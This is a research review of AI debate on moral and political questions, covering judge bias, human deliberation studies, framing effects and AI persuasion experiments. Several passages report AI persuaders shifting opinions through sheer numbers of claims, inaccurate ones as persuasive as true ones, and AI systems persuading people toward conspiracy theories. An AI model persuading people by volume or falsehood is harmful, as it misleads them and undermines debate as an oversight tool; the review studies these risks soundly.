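The judge's consistency fits this explanation. Across repeated runs of the same question, it chose its more frequent side 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancy. Random choices would give 58%, 61% and 64% respectively, because one side usually comes out ahead by luck. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs probably influenced its choices substantially. But they never asked the judge for its own answers before the debates, so the results don't rule out that it kept choosing the same side because that side had better arguments.

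The judge's leanings can't explain all of the results, because o3 won 80% of its simultaneous debates with Gemini even though each model argued both sides equally often. A judge who always chose the same side of a question would have given each model half the wins. To reach 80%, o3 must have won at least 60% of the debates in which it argued the less favoured side. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate on the story questions, but in these debates a more persuasive debater could change the verdict without anyone being able to say whether the new one was better.

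### How to separate the two explanations

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence that AI models share some moral leanings. The survey put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models, and Carro and colleagues took 200 of their questions from it. About half of the scenarios had one clearly preferable action. On the more ambiguous half, most models were uncertain, but some had clear preferences, and the closed-source models tended to agree with one another. Agreement was especially strong among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies from which Carro and colleagues took all of their debaters and their judge.

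More recent models show a similar pattern. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) compared ten models from nine companies by having them choose between pairs of acts. Acts relating to sanctity had the lowest average rating in all ten models, and acts relating to authority had the highest in eight. But the differences were small. Authority acts rated an average of 47 points above sanctity acts, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to choosing the authority act about 57% of the time.

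The debaters in the 2025 study also shared priorities. Whenever keeping a promise conflicted with obeying the law, they put the law first. If all four models give the same answer, a model's own answer is also the popular one, and we can't tell whether it won because it was the model's own or because it was popular.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know what the judge thinks before the debate.

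| Explanation | Judge already agrees with the debater | Judge already disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity is persuasive | Debater does better with its own answer | Debater does better with its own answer |
| Shared leanings decide | Debater does better with its own answer | Debater does worse with its own answer |

The right-hand column is the informative one. To fill it in, researchers would need to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku the 145 questions without a debate, which should be cheap, and then look at the ones where it disagreed with a debater. If there are too few of these, they could use a judge with different views or instruct the judge to hold different views.

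Questions on which the debaters disagree would also help. Suppose o3 thinks the doctor should refuse to castrate the offender and Claude thinks the doctor should agree. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides, so researchers could compare how well the two did on each side. If sincerity helps, o3's advantage over Claude should be larger when they argue for refusal than when they argue for agreeing. This comparison holds the side constant, so the judge's preference for one side would not affect it. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether it contains enough such questions.

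### Questions on which people disagree

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, used questions on which people have no consensus, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had data on human answers, they generally kept only questions on which at most 70% of people agreed. Two copies of a model debated for three rounds and a third copy judged. The judge could call a tie, unlike the judge in the study by Carro and colleagues.

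The researchers compared the number of ties with how often the same model gave a neutral answer when asked directly. Almost all the models were less neutral after a debate on moral dilemmas, controversial questions and matters of taste. There were a few exceptions on other tasks, such as a small Llama model that became more neutral about social norms.

One hope was that debate would identify the value questions it cannot settle. These results are discouraging, because models that could say a question was debatable became more likely to pick a side once they had to judge a debate about it. But a judge may decline to call a tie because one side argued better, and still think the question is open. Radharapu and colleagues also acknowledge that a neutral answer isn't always best, even when people disagree.

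The researchers then had different models debate in front of the same judge. The judge called ties at about the same rate whichever models were debating, and the researchers suggest that a judge's stance is probably inherent. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the models they tested, so the result gives some support to the idea that Haiku had its own leanings in the other study. The support is limited because a judge can call the same number of ties while choosing different winners.

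Another of their tests suggests that a judge's leanings are not enough to produce a verdict. GPT-4o was extremely neutral when it compared one-word answers such as "Yes" and "No". If it had been rewarding the answer it agreed with, it should have preferred one of them even without an argument. However, it was instructed to assess how helpful and detailed the responses were, and one-word answers are neither helpful nor detailed.

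### Models that can change their minds

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied discussions without a separate judge. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide who was at fault. They could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each discussion ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

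When two models answered independently in the first round, they agreed on between 53% and 66% of the posts. GPT-4.1 sided with the writer in at least 79% of cases, while Gemini did so in about 51%. So models from these companies can lean quite differently on contested dilemmas. This is only weak evidence against the rival explanation, because the models had five verdicts to choose from and the posts were more contested than many of the questions Carro and colleagues used.

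When both models answered at the same time in each round, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. It revised its first verdict in only 6 of 1,000 discussions with Gemini, while Gemini revised its own in 41%. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 readily agreed with the model that had answered before it. Its discussions with Claude ended in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

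Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each time GPT-4.1 saw another model give a verdict earlier in the same round, its odds of giving that verdict were 9.2 times higher. For example, if it would otherwise have blamed the writer 20% of the time, seeing one other model do so would raise this to about 70%. The corresponding figure for Claude was 1.03, which is almost no effect.

GPT-4.1 might seem to hold firm moral views in the simultaneous discussions but not in the sequential ones. Speaking order also had a different effect than in the debates with a judge. In the sequential discussions, the first speaker had more influence because the next model could adopt its verdict. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker had to disagree and then had the last word. The second speaker's advantage is therefore specific to debates in which the sides are fixed and a separate judge decides.

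When the models began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the values they mentioned became 30 to 60% more similar, compared with 6 to 17% when they never reached agreement. The models may have persuaded each other, or they may have adopted a verdict first and then repeated the reasons that came with it, and the experiment can't show which. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each discussion only once, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

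A debater's starting views are also easy to change. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues assigned each AI agent an age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality, then had the agents debate 131 relationship dilemmas. These personas affected both the agents' initial positions and the outcomes of the debates. Choosing the personas would therefore give a developer some influence over the verdicts, even without changing the models or the questions.

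### Missing human judges

A limited search found no experiments up to October 2026 in which people judged AI debates on value questions. Two studies from 2026 come close. In one of them, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people gave their view on two dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley, then read an AI-written argument against that view. About 32% reversed their judgment when the sacrifice meant diverting the trolley, and 37% when it meant pushing someone off a footbridge. Participants were given no argument for their original view, so the study is closer to consultancy than to debate.

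In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had people discuss everyday dilemmas with an AI system that gave good reasons for its advice, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, but absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. If people judge debates the same way, a debater might gain little from a better argument but lose from an obviously bad one. That loss could be more likely in a debate because an opponent would have an incentive to point out bad arguments.

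Carro and colleagues suggest that future studies measure judges' prior beliefs and test whether debate reduces their influence. This would be easier with human judges, because researchers could recruit people who already disagree with the models about promises, punishment or obeying the law. Those people would supply the cases in the right-hand column of the table above.

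## How people respond to argument on moral and political questions

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, psychologists studied how small groups settle on answers to questions with and without a right answer. On an algebra problem, one member who has the solution can convince the others by showing the working. Nobody can do the same on a question such as how severely to punish an offender, and the view that most members held at the start tends to prevail.

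### Demonstrable answers

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) call the first kind of task intellective and the second kind judgmental. The kind of task can greatly affect how often a group is right. Suppose each member of a five-person group independently has a 30% chance of having the right answer. The group will be right 83% of the time if one correct member is enough to persuade the rest, but only 16% of the time if the majority decides.

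Laughlin and Ellis set four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

1. The group agrees on a system for working out the answer, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer within that system. A single equation with two unknowns would fail this condition.
3. Members with the wrong answer know enough to recognise the right one when they see it.
4. Members with the right answer have the ability, motivation and time to show that it is right.

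Group members who have the correct solution may not always explain it to the others. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies have watched groups at work, so it is unclear how often correct members do so.

Debate is well designed to meet three of these conditions. The debaters give the judge missing information, the honest debater has a motive to explain because she wants to win, and the judge only has to recognise a good answer. But debate cannot make the judge and the debaters agree on how to work out the answer. When the question is about a story, they all accept that the answer depends on the text. They may have no such agreement about a promise. The judge may think that promises matter only because breaking them hurts people, while a debater argues that they bind us even when nobody would be hurt. More time and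 information would not give them a shared way to settle this.

A debater can still demonstrate some parts of a moral argument. Suppose a judge opposes every law that restricts adults for their own good, but supports compulsory seat belts. A debater can show that these views conflict, because everyone involved accepts the same logic, but cannot show in the same way which view the judge should give up.

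Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, examined two ways that discussion changes people's preferences. Informational influence works through facts and arguments, and normative influence works through the wish to conform. Kaplan expected facts and arguments to matter more on intellective issues and conformity to matter more on judgmental ones.

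A group's purpose also affects how its members respond to argument. In *Effectiveness of informational and normative influences in group decision-making*, participants exchanged notes with four supposed fellow members. The researchers had written these members' notes to influence participants through either arguments or pressure to conform. Arguments had more influence when the instructions stressed reaching the best decision, and pressure to conform had more when the instructions stressed harmony. So a judge's instructions might affect how much weight the judge gives to arguments, even on a question without a demonstrable answer.

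A debate between two AI systems also removes one source of pressure to conform, because the judge hears only one debater on each side. The pressure could return if a debater cites an opinion poll or says that all decent people agree. Banning all such appeals would be too broad, because public opinion is sometimes relevant, as when a city wants to know whether residents would accept a new bus lane.

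### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Argument may still affect people's values. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested its effect in ordinary philosophy classes. They divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, and then discussed it for 50 minutes. The other group read and discussed an article about giving to charity.

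About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had expected no change in purchases, because ethics professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating about as much of it.

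The arguments may not have caused all of this change. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and students could watch a video with footage from factory farms. In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) used assistants with a variety of diets and showed the video in only about half of the classes.

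Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54% among students who answered the questions both before and after the class. The video had no detectable effect on their opinions. Students whose teaching assistant mentioned being a vegetarian agreed more than students whose teaching assistant mentioned eating meat, but even the second group moved towards Rachels's conclusion. Receipts were available for only 113 of these students. The share of their purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the class.

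The second study had no comparison group for opinions, so other influences during the term could account for part of its 17-point rise. The first study had one and found a 14-point difference. Together, the results make it fairly likely that reading and discussing an argument changed some students' moral views, even without a shocking film or a vegetarian teacher.

Students also showed signs of conformity. At the end of each class in the second study, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39% did, but the rate ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. A classroom vote taken at that moment would have measured the combined effect of the announcement and the article.

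The topic suited such a study unusually well. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose it partly because students' opinions about meat vary and are probably unstable, and partly because most philosophers who write about it think that eating less factory-farmed meat is morally better. They could therefore predict which way good arguments should move people. On a topic like abortion, good arguments might move students in both directions. If 20% became more supportive and 20% became less supportive by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though 40% of the class had changed their minds.

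The assigned reading was also one-sided, although students heard objections during the discussion. The studies therefore show that a good case against eating meat can change students' opinions, but they do not show whether students would resist an equally skilful case for eating meat.

### Small groups and moral dilemmas

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) studied discussions with no assigned conclusion among 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at another in Vancouver. In one scenario, a family is hiding from soldiers and the parents smother their crying baby so that the others survive. Each person rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. Groups of three then had two minutes to discuss it and agree on a rating if they could.

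Opinions were strong, with between 34% and 56% of people choosing either 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Groups whose members started further apart were less likely to agree.

The researchers then tested whether groups reached agreement because a majority won over the third person. One group might have ratings of 0, 9 and 10, and another 0, 5 and 10. If majorities drive agreement, the first group should agree more easily, because two of its members already nearly agree, whereas the second should do better if agreement depends on someone in the middle. In both cities, groups with more evenly spread ratings were more likely to agree.

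Agreement was also more likely when the person in the middle was confident. That person's opinion had more weight in the group's rating than either of the others, and the weight increased with confidence. Navajas and his co-authors call such people "confident grays" and suggest that they act as mediators. But the experiment did not assign confidence at random, so confident moderates may have been more common in groups that would have agreed anyway.

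The result complicates the idea that majorities decide judgmental questions. It may depend on the rating scale, because a group rating something out of 10 can compromise on 5, but a jury has to convict or acquit. Most debate experiments, like jury trials, have had two fixed answers. The original proposal for debate let each AI system choose its own answer, so a debater could offer a compromise, such as allowing abortion up to a certain week. This might help a judge who thinks both extremes are wrong.

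People in Buenos Aires could revise their private ratings after the discussion. The group's average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and less extreme in 42.5%, so discussion did not reliably make people more moderate. The moderating shifts were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for shifts toward the extremes.

When a group agreed, the person at one extreme had usually moved towards the person at the other, which suggests that group members had not simply accepted a number to finish the task. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* also found that people's private ratings of moral dilemmas were closer together after a group discussion. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), pairs tried to agree on how right or wrong something was, and they succeeded more often than other people expected when imagining the same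 conversations.

But a shared rating of 5 can come from mutual understanding or from splitting the difference. Suppose one parent thinks a teenager should be home by ten and the other says midnight. They may choose eleven because each has accepted some of the other's reasons, or because they are tired of arguing, and we can't tell which from the time alone.

### Mediation by the Habermas Machine

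In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained an AI system to produce agreement on questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

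A group of about five people used the system as follows:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined these predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants ranked the selected statements and privately criticised the winner.
5. The system used their criticisms to write new versions, which the participants ranked again.

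In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who received some training and could earn a generous bonus. People preferred the AI statement 56% of the time. In three further groups of participants, 64% to 68% preferred the revised statement to the first one. People might prefer a revision because they had worked on it, so the researchers also tested revisions written without access to the criticisms. Participants ranked these lower, which is evidence that the criticisms improved the statements.

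Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after exchanging opinions directly. A group's agreement score was the difference between the percentages of its members on each side. If three people in a group of five support a lower voting age and two oppose it, the score is 60 − 40 = 20. The score rises to 60 if one opponent changes sides, but also if two supporters do, because there are then four opponents and one supporter. It therefore measures how much a group agrees, regardless of which position the majority holds.

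There is some evidence that training the system to win endorsement did not lead it to write vague statements that nobody could object to, such as "any change to the voting age needs careful thought." A separate set of readers judged the AI statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. Tessler and colleagues also found that the revised statements took up criticisms from the minority, although support for the majority position still increased.

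The Habermas Machine study is one of the few careful tests of an AI tool for supporting deliberation. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models do this. The study's results show that researchers can train and evaluate an AI system on contested political questions without an answer key, as long as they count endorsement as success. Researchers could ask a debate judge for similar endorsements, for instance whether each debater had described the judge's concerns fairly. But the Habermas Machine had to satisfy people on both sides at once, whereas a debater only has to win over the judge.

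### AI persuaders against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offered prizes for changing people's minds, an incentive that is usually absent when people discuss a dilemma or write a group statement together. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

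The human experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue for, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

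| Persuader | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

These shifts are relative to a conversation about something unrelated to politics. AI systems shifted people's views more than every human group did, by between 4.1 points (over the coached debaters) and 8.2 points (over randomly recruited people). Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

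The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message and wrote each one in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced the checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to about 12.

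Across persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

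In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or listening and open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

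These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody argued for the other side. People who cannot spot a false claim alone may do better when an opponent points it out, as judges did in the experiments with known answers. An opponent would also have an equal chance to provide information. The number of claims could still be a problem, because a debater limited to 100 words cannot answer 37 claims. Word limits apply to both sides, but a false claim may take one sentence to make and several to correct.

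### A changed mind, a better-informed mind and a lasting view

These studies measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse. If someone who opposes votes for 16-year-olds talks to an AI system and becomes a supporter, they have changed their mind. If they now know more true things about how young people vote, they are also better informed. If they still support the change next year after thinking about it again, they have a view they continue to endorse.

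Any of these can happen without the others. The person might change sides because of an invented statistic and end up less well informed than before. They might learn a lot about turnout and still think that 16 is too young to vote. Or they might change sides for a good reason, forget the reason, and drift back.

Most of the studies measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they became better informed. Asking people whether they learned something is not a good substitute, because in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones. Researchers would need to test people on the facts after the conversation. They could do this even when the main question has no known answer, as long as it rests on some factual premises.

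The changes mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated their positions a second time. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

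Some effects of classroom teaching have lasted and others have faded. In the first meat study, purchases remained lower for at least several weeks. Jalil and co-authors (2020) taught economics students about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of vegetarian food. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' campus purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

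Researchers cannot judge a change of mind only by asking people later whether they hold the same view. People may keep an opinion simply because they never think about it again, and a view that fades may not have been a mistake. For example, someone may stop buying vegetarian lunches because the canteen makes them badly, and still believe that eating meat is wrong. Researchers would also need to remind people of the arguments, correct any false claims they heard, and ask whether they are still glad to have changed their minds.

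The difference matters for training because debaters learn from a verdict the judge gives immediately. If the political conversations had been training data, the systems would have been rewarded for the full average shift of 12.9 points, though only about a seventh of it remained months later. Developers could ask a sample of judges for a second verdict after a delay and check whether the same debaters still win. This would be slow, but it would not require knowing the correct answer.

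### Good reasons and persuasive skill

These findings could mean that people change their moral and political views for reasons they accept. Students who read Rachels's article did not need the film to be convinced, and some changed what they bought for lunch. Criticism improved the group statements written by the Habermas Machine. Landes, Francis and Everett found that absurd reasons may make moral advice less persuasive, which suggests that people notice at least some of an argument's content.

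People who disagree about a conclusion can recognise each other's reasons. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* examined whether people on opposite sides of moral issues agree about which kinds of argument apply to those issues. In the United States, agreement across 194 opinions was 0.82. Random sampling would have limited the score to about 0.85 even if the two sides had agreed perfectly. In the United Kingdom, agreement was 0.73 against a limit of 0.78.

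A judge who supports assisted dying and one who opposes it may both see that arguments about suffering are relevant. Debaters could therefore raise considerations that both judges recognise, and both could object to an irrelevant one. This is encouraging for debate, but the judges might still reach opposite verdicts because they could disagree about how much a relevant argument should count.

The other reading is that skilful persuaders can move people in either direction. In the political conversations, false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI systems persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories, and others in which AI systems persuaded people to adopt them. In the study of trolley dilemmas, about a third of people reversed their judgment after reading an AI argument against it, whichever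 side they had taken.

The evidence on politics does not fully support the second reading. Hackenburg and colleagues had every persuader argue for the same side of each issue, and the debaters had chosen the sides they expected to argue most persuasively, so we do not know whether an AI could have moved people just as far in the opposite direction. The meat studies leave the same question open because their reading material was also one-sided.

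Researchers could test whether persuaders' skill alone explains changes in opinion by randomly assigning people to hear the case for or against a proposal from equally skilled persuaders. If the case for lowering the voting age raised support by 12 points and the case against lowered it by 12, skill would be enough to explain the results. If the case against lowered it by only 3 points, something besides skill would have helped the case for lowering the voting age. That case might have had better reasons or been closer to what people already wanted to believe. To tell which, the researchers would also need to compare people who began on different sides.

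Debate could still be useful if arguments were equally persuasive in both directions, because the two effects would work against each other. If the effects simply added up, a judge who heard both cases would end with their original view, perhaps with more information. Since the debaters are copies of the same system, neither should have a large advantage in general skill. A greater worry is that a persuasive technique may suit one side of a question better than the other, regardless of that side's merits.

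Making many claims may be such a technique. In the earlier example of whether a country should treat everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, the debater in favour can cite waiting lists, survival rates, costs and the experience of many other countries. The debater against may rely mainly on one principle, that silence is not consent. If judges respond to the number of checkable claims, as people in the political conversations seemed to do, they may favour the first side even when they would accept the principle on reflection. An equal word limit would not prevent this, because the first debater could fit more facts into the same space. Experimenters could test this by having the debater in favour make the same case twice, once with many statistics and once with only the most important one, and checking whether the verdict changes.

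## Order and wording effects on moral verdicts

A judge's verdict can also change when the arguments stay the same. Psychologists call this an order effect if the only cause is a different sequence of cases or arguments, and a framing effect if the only cause is different wording of the same facts. Both are a concern for debate, since the debaters choose their own words and one of them usually speaks last.

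### The same outcomes in different words

The best-known framing experiment is in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). People were asked to imagine that a disease would probably kill 600 people and that the government could choose between two programmes. One group read that "200 people will be saved" under the first programme, while the second had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second carried a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would.

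In the first group, 72% of people chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. Each person saw just one version, so the experiment does not show directly who would have switched. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently with the other wording.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, although philosophers discuss such cases for a living. The order even affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. This difference did not recur in the follow-up study, where the figures were 59% and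 62%.

The follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two of three variants of the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. In the "switch" case, someone diverts it towards one person. In the "push" case, they shove a hiker in front of it, and in the "drop" case, they pull a lever that drops a person into its path.

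On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of the switch case was 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Ratings of the push case changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Someone who has just condemned pushing a hiker may feel they should also condemn diverting the boxcar.

Participants also read two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's. In the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned lives saved.

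| Verdict | One version | The other version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman: chooses the certain option | 72% ("saved") | 22% ("die") | 50 points |
| Philosophers: choose the gamble | 79% ("die") | 32% ("saved") | 47 points |
| Other academics: choose the gamble | 83% ("die") | 43% ("saved") | 40 points |
| All participants: push and switch equally bad | 45% (push first) | 24% (switch first) | 21 points |

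Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce these effects by making half of the participants reflect. They made these participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case". These participants took up to twice as long, but neither the order effects nor the framing effects became detectably smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. This gives no sign that specialists are immune to order effects, though with only 99 of them, it does not show that they are more susceptible than their colleagues.

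### How many people change their minds

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that most moral judgments would stay the same if the order or wording changed. She collected studies that reported what percentage of people made a judgment under each of two conditions, and subtracted one percentage from the other. In one study, people read about a man who lies about a defect to sell his car to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% thought it was worse to deceive a friend than a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. By her method, 22% of people would have given a different answer in the other order. The average across the significant effects was 20%, which leaves 80% of judgments unchanged.

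Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it involves choosing a programme, and someone can prefer a programme without judging it morally right. A debate judge might have to make a choice ("Which policy should the city adopt?") or a moral judgment ("Is this policy unjust?"), and framing may affect choices more.

Her subtraction gives only the minimum share of people who would switch. Suppose 60% of people approve of an action under one wording and 40% under another. The share who would switch could be only 20%, but it could also be 100%, if the 60% who approve under the first wording would disapprove under the second and the other 40% would do the reverse. Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody switches against the general trend. This seems reasonable if a wording pushes everyone in the same direction, but comparing two separate groups cannot confirm it. For this reason, Rehren and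 Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers also need to give both versions to the same people.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. The effect was measured with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. When different people read the two descriptions, the average effect was d = 0.50. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published literature, and correcting for this statistically reduced the estimate to 0.22.

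If people are evenly divided on a question and their leanings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other. That 20-point difference matches Demaree-Cotton's average. An effect of 0.22 means about 54% and 46%, a difference less than half as large.

The two sides disagree more about whether the effect is acceptable than about its size. Demaree-Cotton thinks a judgment that would survive a change of frame 80% of the time is probably reliable enough to trust unless we find a reason not to. McDonald and colleagues object to her subtraction, and argue that even modest unreliability matters when mistakes have serious consequences. In a debate, the effect also matters more when judges are closely divided. A wording that lowers a debater's support by 20 percentage points would make her lose if 55% of judges would otherwise side with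 her, but she would still win easily if 85% would.

Many moral judgments may be more stable than those in the experiments. Demaree-Cotton notes that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, such as views on abortion, and that runaway trolleys are far from everyday life. In several studies, order had no detectable effect on whether people thought it was wrong to push a man off a footbridge. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh discusses an experiment in which framing did not affect which features of a case people intuitively saw as morally relevant. If this holds more widely, a judge might recognise that consent matters to organ donation under any wording, even though the wording affects how much weight the judge gives it.

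But developers are unlikely to need a debate to establish that cruelty is wrong. They would use debate on questions that people find difficult, where opinions are probably weaker. Real disputes can also contain several frames at once. Suppose a description of a policy contains three, each with a 20% chance of changing the verdict, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would change it is

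1 − 0.8³ = 49%

Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility herself and says she knows of no research on how several frames combine. Their effects might overlap or cancel out, in which case 49% would be too high.

### AI judges and the word "no"

An AI judge might have these problems too. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to four language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", whatever the question was.

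404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The questions "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" describe the same choice, so a consistent person would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The models often answered "no" to both.

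Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that wording affected people's answers much less than the models', and describes three further studies by the same researchers. The models remained inconsistent when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and used everyday conflicts from Reddit in separate studies. The last study compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without this training did not, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier concluded that developers cannot find such biases just by asking people how good a model's answers are. Each "no" may look sensible by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares the answers to both wordings.

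More recent models have different weaknesses. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials. A model that answers "yes" too often may be biased toward the word "yes", toward whichever answer comes first, or toward whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately and found that the largest biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. But several of the newest models seemed consistent when Huang only reversed the question, even though they were substantially biased toward one type of verdict.

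Opposing tendencies could produce this result. For example, a model might tend to agree with any proposal but also avoid the word "yes". If the two tendencies were equally strong, reversing the question would make little difference, but the model could still favour one verdict when the answers were "A" and "B". Asking the models to reason first changed the biases without removing them. Huang had more success when the models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified them. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the results closely matched a separate measure that used graded ratings instead of yes or no.

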